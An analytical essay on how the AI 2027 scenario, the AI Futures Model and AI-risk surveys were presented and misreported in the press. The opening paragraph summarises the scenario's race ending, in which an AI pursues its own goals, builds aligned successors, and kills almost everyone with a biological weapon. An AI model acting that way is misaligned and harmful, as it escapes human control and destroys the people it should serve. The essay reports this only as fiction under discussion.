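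The scenario branches at that vote. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and its AI builds successors that share the AI's goals instead of human ones. By 2030 the AI controls an economy of robots and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to be safe, although the company never has enough time to be sure.

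Both endings share everything before the vote, including the arrival in 2027 of AI that can automate its own development. The branches therefore differ in outcome but not in when such AI arrives, so a reader who expected it in 2035 found no scenario with that date. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues worked with scenarios that differed in how fast AI improves. Branching of that kind would have shown a spread of dates.

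Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they finished the race ending first, then wrote the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland, speaking from memory, told AXRP that the team also wanted to work out what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it. He added that they worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

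The AI 2027 team tried to write a good ending for a world in which slowing down for two or three months isn't enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't find one with believable politics. Lifland agreed with his interviewer that the published slowdown ending needs several pieces of good luck, and the team considered the race ending more likely. A reader who sees the two endings side by side could easily treat them as equally probable, as with the OECD's four scenarios.

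At least some journalists conveyed that the story had more than one ending. The Independent described human extinction as the "more drastic possible outcome", and TechCentral.ie also presented it as one possibility. Two articles are not much evidence, but they are consistent with the story's structure, which gave journalists a reason to present the outcome as only possible but no reason to present the year that way.

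### Where readers could find the spread

On the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess". In a footnote to that sentence, they explain that their median dates for AGI are somewhat later and that the story shows "something like our mode". Most people would probably take "best guess" to mean a central estimate, so the footnote changes the sentence's meaning.

A note just before the events of 2027 gives more of the spread. The forecasts up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends, while later ones are much less certain because AI is by then speeding up its own development. In the story, AI takes one year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. The authors call this roughly their median guess and consider it plausible that the change would happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks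 to five years. If it began in January 2027, it would finish in December 2031 at the slow end of that range.

The scenario therefore uses the mode for the arrival date and the median for the speed of what follows, which readers would learn only by reading both notes.

In April 2025, the authors' forecasts and those from their models had several central dates, according to records the AI Futures Project later published. The "superhuman coder" in the table is an earlier milestone, an AI that does the coding for AI research better, faster and more cheaply than people.

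| Figure in April 2025 | Year |
|---|---|
| Title of the scenario | 2027 |
| Median for a superhuman coder, in two versions of the group's model | 2027 and 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022 and was still 2027 when the team started writing. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so the team left it where it was. The year in the title was therefore the lead author's median when writing began and a mode by publication.

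The story and the numerical forecasts published with it were also less closely connected than they looked. The team copied its forecast of computing power into the story, but it finished the forecasts of arrival dates and speed much later, and Lifland described those as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The story did not illustrate the centre of the published distributions, though a reader might have assumed it did.

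Lifland also pointed out that a story made entirely of likely steps can be less eventful than the future its author expects. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. But over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, although he added that each one would have given critics something improbable to attack.

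The same reasoning applies to delays. If each of a dozen possible setbacks is unlikely, the story will contain none of them, so it will tend to reach its milestones before the forecaster's median dates.

### A year in the title

The attention *AI 2027* received was roughly in the top tenth of outcomes Lifland had expected. He told AXRP that people focused on the arrival date more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the name. He thought this was partly good, because many readers came to believe that advanced AI could arrive soon. But some took 2027 as the exact date, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. The team had also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but the results disappointed him.

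Critics replied in online discussions that anyone could have predicted this reaction to a title with a year in it. That seems right, since the title is the only part of a forecast that people see without opening it. Kokotajlo answered that the team had used a survey to choose the name, and that his two favourites had also contained 2027. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

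Other people defended the title, arguing that a vaguer one would have attracted less attention and that a year is an honest summary of a story set in that year. Someone also pointed out that a later year would not have protected the authors' reputation for long, because a scenario called "AI 2029" would also lose credibility if AI still looked like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027.

The disagreement is partly about the scenario's purpose. A year in the title helps make people consider an early date they would otherwise have ignored, but it makes it harder to tell them how probable that date is. *AI 2027* aimed to do both, and relied on a footnote to convey the probability.

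### What newspapers made of the update

In December 2025 the group released an interactive model of AI progress, which it introduced in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Several news outlets then reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. In January the group listed three kinds of error in their articles:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident that an AI milestone would arrive in 2027.
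- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's output.
- The same four newspapers took the model's default forecast for Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's settings.

The note the group had added to the front page of *AI 2027* in November didn't prevent the errors. Journalists writing about a new model had little reason to reread the introduction to an old scenario, so a correction probably needs to appear alongside each new figure.

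Some headlines also changed the event. Inc's, which read in part "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", put the event three years too early and presented one branch of a scenario as a prediction. In the story, humanity dies out in 2030, and only in the race ending. Lifland told AXRP that many of the authors gave roughly even odds that a hostile AI would kill everyone, as happens in that ending, and that he put the chance below 50%.

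The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left" before the end of humanity. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had a subheading about a "doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end. The new model forecasts when AI will automate coding and surpass people at mental work, not when humanity will end. Giving a distribution over those dates can't prevent this kind of error, because the error is about what the dates refer to.

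TechCentral.ie, which was not on the group's list, seems to have made a similar mistake about whose forecast it was. It reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2032, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The article also put possible human extinction in the mid-2030s, several years later than in the story.

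The Independent conveyed more of the uncertainty than its place on the list suggests. It quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, gave his new estimate of "around 2030", and added that a lot of uncertainty remained. Readers learned that the date was uncertain, but not how uncertain. His full distribution was available but would have been harder to fit into a sentence.

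Some of the confusion came from the group's own figures. The December announcement said that improvements to the model had moved the median for fully automated coding roughly three to five years later than in the old model. Lifland estimated that his personal forecasts had moved by one to three years and Kokotajlo's by about two, so a journalist who relied on the announcement would have reported a larger delay than the shift in either man's own forecasts. The group admitted that the comparison was tricky because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

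The list can't show what share of the coverage was wrong, because the people who compiled it felt misquoted and had no reason to count the articles that got the forecast right. It also can't show how much the endings and the footnote helped, because this episode, unlike the experiments on inflation forecasts, had no comparison group. The same newspapers might have done worse with a bare statement that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027.

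A better test would give journalists or readers the same scenario with and without the year in its title, then ask them a week later what it predicted. To study press coverage, researchers could collect every article about a set of forecasts and record whether each article included a range. The set should include one that names no date, such as the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes a range of trajectories to 2030. That would show whether reporters add a date when the forecaster doesn't give one.

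### Whose forecast an interactive model shows

An interactive model lets readers change an assumption and see the date move, which should suit an uncertain forecast well. But it shows a default date before they change anything, and most people who want a figure will copy that one, as they would a number in a headline.

The default date on the group's website depended on three choices. One was to use Lifland's assumptions, because he was the first author of the model. A note in the top left corner explained this, but journalists attributed the result to Kokotajlo, who is better known. Another was to set every input to its median.

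The third choice was to display the model's output instead of its authors' adjusted forecasts. In January, Lifland's forecast for automated coding was about 18 months later than the model's date with his own settings. His forecast for AI that matches the best human experts was about 18 months earlier than the model's, because he thought the model underestimated how quickly AI would improve after coding was automated.

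The group responded by making Kokotajlo's settings the default, and it also published a table that separates modes, medians and model outputs. The new default should prevent people from attributing Lifland's figure to Kokotajlo, but only because the date they copy now comes from Kokotajlo's settings. That date is still a model output and may not match his own forecast. Opening on a range, or asking visitors to choose an author first, would address more of the problem, but it would also frustrate visitors who want a quick answer.

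The model has since become more complicated. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding. Each author weights the three methods differently, and visitors can switch between them in a menu. This shows more of the reasons for the spread, but it also gives visitors more single dates to take away.

The August update also included a measure that doesn't depend on choosing a date. The group compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with events and estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as predicted. If that ratio held from publication onwards, superintelligence would arrive between about spring 2028 and early 2029, instead of in December 2027 as in the story. This is only an illustration, because progress accelerates in the story and a small difference in speed could grow. But readers can use the ratio to judge the scenario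 as it unfolds, without waiting for a particular year to pass.

### How the authors now state their own dates

Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. People misinterpreted his own views, so he wrote them down in one place, *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it exists by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

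These are the three quartiles that some people recommend as a standard format, and here they correct the impression left by the scenario's title. One of its co-authors gave only a one-in-four chance that something less advanced than the story's superintelligence would arrive by 2027. The dates also show the skew, with seven years between the first quartile and the median and eleven between the median and the third.

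Alexander gives reasons for different parts of the distribution. AGI could come early if AI speeds up its own development, or later if a shortage of computing power holds progress back or AI can't learn continuously on the job. The probability he gives to dates after 2045 mostly reflects the chance that he is wrong about everything. A reader who remembers one of these reasons may also remember that the forecast had another side, which a list of percentiles doesn't help with. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the version with reasons to a list of percentiles.

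He also forecasts how long it would take to go from AI that could do 90% of these jobs to AI that actually does half of the work, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Medians don't generally add, especially when the distributions are skewed or when an early arrival would also make adoption faster. Adding his two medians to get 2044 therefore may not give the median date for AI doing half of all knowledge work jobs. An article that quoted 2044 would attribute to Alexander a forecast he never made.

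The AI Futures Project itself still summarises changes to its forecasts with medians. In April 2026 it reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. It defined the milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

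This was a clear improvement on the newspapers' comparisons, because it compared medians for the same person and the same event. It also shows how hard it is to avoid reducing a forecast to a single number. To describe a change in a distribution fully, the group would have to cover both ends as well as the middle, but readers ask about the change in the median.

### AI 2040

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how the world could avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues had insisted that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation and that its goal was predictive accuracy, whereas *AI 2040* sets out a plan. Because both titles contain a year, someone who noticed only the titles could conclude that the group had moved its predicted date back by 13 years.

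The early coverage mostly avoided that mistake. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the document as a call to slow the race to superintelligence through a deal between the major powers. It quoted Thomas Larsen, a co-author of both scenarios, who wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The main number was therefore the length of a transition the group hoped governments would choose.

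Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a long Hungarian article, mentioned five possible scenarios in its headline. It explained that the group intends such documents as strategic scenarios, not prophecies. It also reported the group's actual forecast that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within the next one to ten years.

A range of one to ten years runs from mid-2027 to mid-2036 and has no central figure to extract. Qubit repeated it unchanged. The phrase is short and sounds like ordinary speech, which may make it easier to quote than a chart or percentiles. But the word "probably" doesn't indicate how much probability lies outside the range, and readers can't tell whether the earlier years are more likely than the later ones.

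The article was less careful with another range. It reported that the team's members put the chance of a misaligned AI causing literal human extinction at between 10% and 30%. It didn't make clear whether some members said 10% and others 30%, or they were all unsure.

Qubit also described an informal crowd forecast. Kokotajlo had asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own research. He then asked how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or about one month. Describing the show of hands by its typical answers left out the people who couldn't imagine any slowdown and those who expected a long one.

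Two articles are not enough evidence that the public understood *AI 2040*. The words "Plan A" in the title may have helped, since journalists see what kind of document it is before they reach the year. They may also be less tempted to misquote a plan than a predicted date of catastrophe.

### Medians drawn as a line

People usually show how opinion about AI has changed by plotting one central date for each year and joining the points. The 80,000 Hours chart that Ord reproduces does this with Metaculus forecasts, so it leaves out the spread that Metaculus collects. In August 2025, the middle half of the crowd's distribution for general AI still covered 14 years. A band around the line would have shown whether the crowd had become more certain or had only moved its forecast earlier.

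In its January post, the AI Futures Project drew the same kind of graph for Kokotajlo and Lifland. It chose medians because that was the statistic for which it had the most past statements. Some of the points required guesswork:

- In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040. The group turned this into a median of about 2070, with a question mark.
- In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. The group used this as his median for AGI, although it is a different event.
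- In 2021 Lifland's forecast for transformative AI was roughly a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. The graph needed only the 2060.

Kokotajlo's line drops by 20 years between early 2020 and November 2020, from 2050 to 2030. Part of the drop may come from a change in what was plotted, because the first point is an inferred median for one event and the second is a stated probability for another. The group published the original statements below the graph, so a careful reader can discover this, but copies of the image alone omit them. The loss is clearest in Lifland's 2021 forecast, because he had originally given three points on the curve.

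The press drew a similar line in words after AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026. Researchers had answered the questions in December 2024, so the results were already well over 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungary, listed the median years from four surveys for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people:

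| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio highlighted the fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18. The comparison is accurate, but it makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. Eight of the 27 years' difference had passed between the surveys, and researchers had moved their predicted date only 19 years earlier. Any chart that counts the years remaining has this problem, including the one based on Metaculus, and it matters more when the forecasts being compared are further apart.

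The article gave no range for any of the four dates. But it did report that the 50% date was 2042 when the survey asked about automating tasks and 2098 when it asked about automating every occupation, and that the researchers could not fully explain the gap. On this point the news site did better than most of the academic papers Adamczewski checked. The two dates don't show how uncertain any researcher is, but they do stop a reader from treating 2042 as a settled expert view.

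Portfolio reported far more of the range of answers when it covered the dangers of AI. On the general question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, it reported an average answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%. When three versions of the question were pooled, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio also warned that these figures are judgements about an unprecedented risk, not measured frequencies.

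The same journalist, working from the same survey, printed only medians for the date but several points of the distribution for the risk. One likely reason is the form of the figures. "A quarter of researchers say at least 25%" can be printed without a chart. A survey team that wants the spread reported could write a similar sentence for dates, such as "a quarter of researchers expect this before a certain year". It would describe only the researchers' disagreement, but that is still more than a median conveys.

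This single article can't show how often reporters included a range. Portfolio also explained that the survey's sample of researchers has limits. The survey analysed answers from 1,580 people, with a response rate of 10%, and its organisers thought it probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

### Eighteen probabilities without a total

Forecasters can also publish many probabilities and ask people not to combine them. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged 18 of the categories more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody took further action, and five with cost-effective precautions.

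The researchers warned against merging the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and one kind of harm can lead to another. For example, if each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. The survey gives no estimate of where the actual chance falls between these figures.

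IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* followed the warning and gave no total. It reported that only 26.8% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, even though this was the most common choice. It also explained that the experts had spread their probability between catastrophic and moderate harm, so they were unsure how bad the damage would be. A trade publication can evidently report a spread of probabilities when the source material describes it in words.

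The conditions attached to the forecasts were reported less clearly. IDM wrote that the experts had judged 18 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, but did not say in that sentence that the estimates assumed no further precautions. It gave the lower figures further down. The heading for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 result also left out its condition.

Readers could also misjudge what the experts meant by a catastrophe. Under the definition, either more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion was enough. IDM printed this definition in its second sentence, before any of the percentages, but people who read only the headline saw the word "catastrophic" and a year, without a probability.
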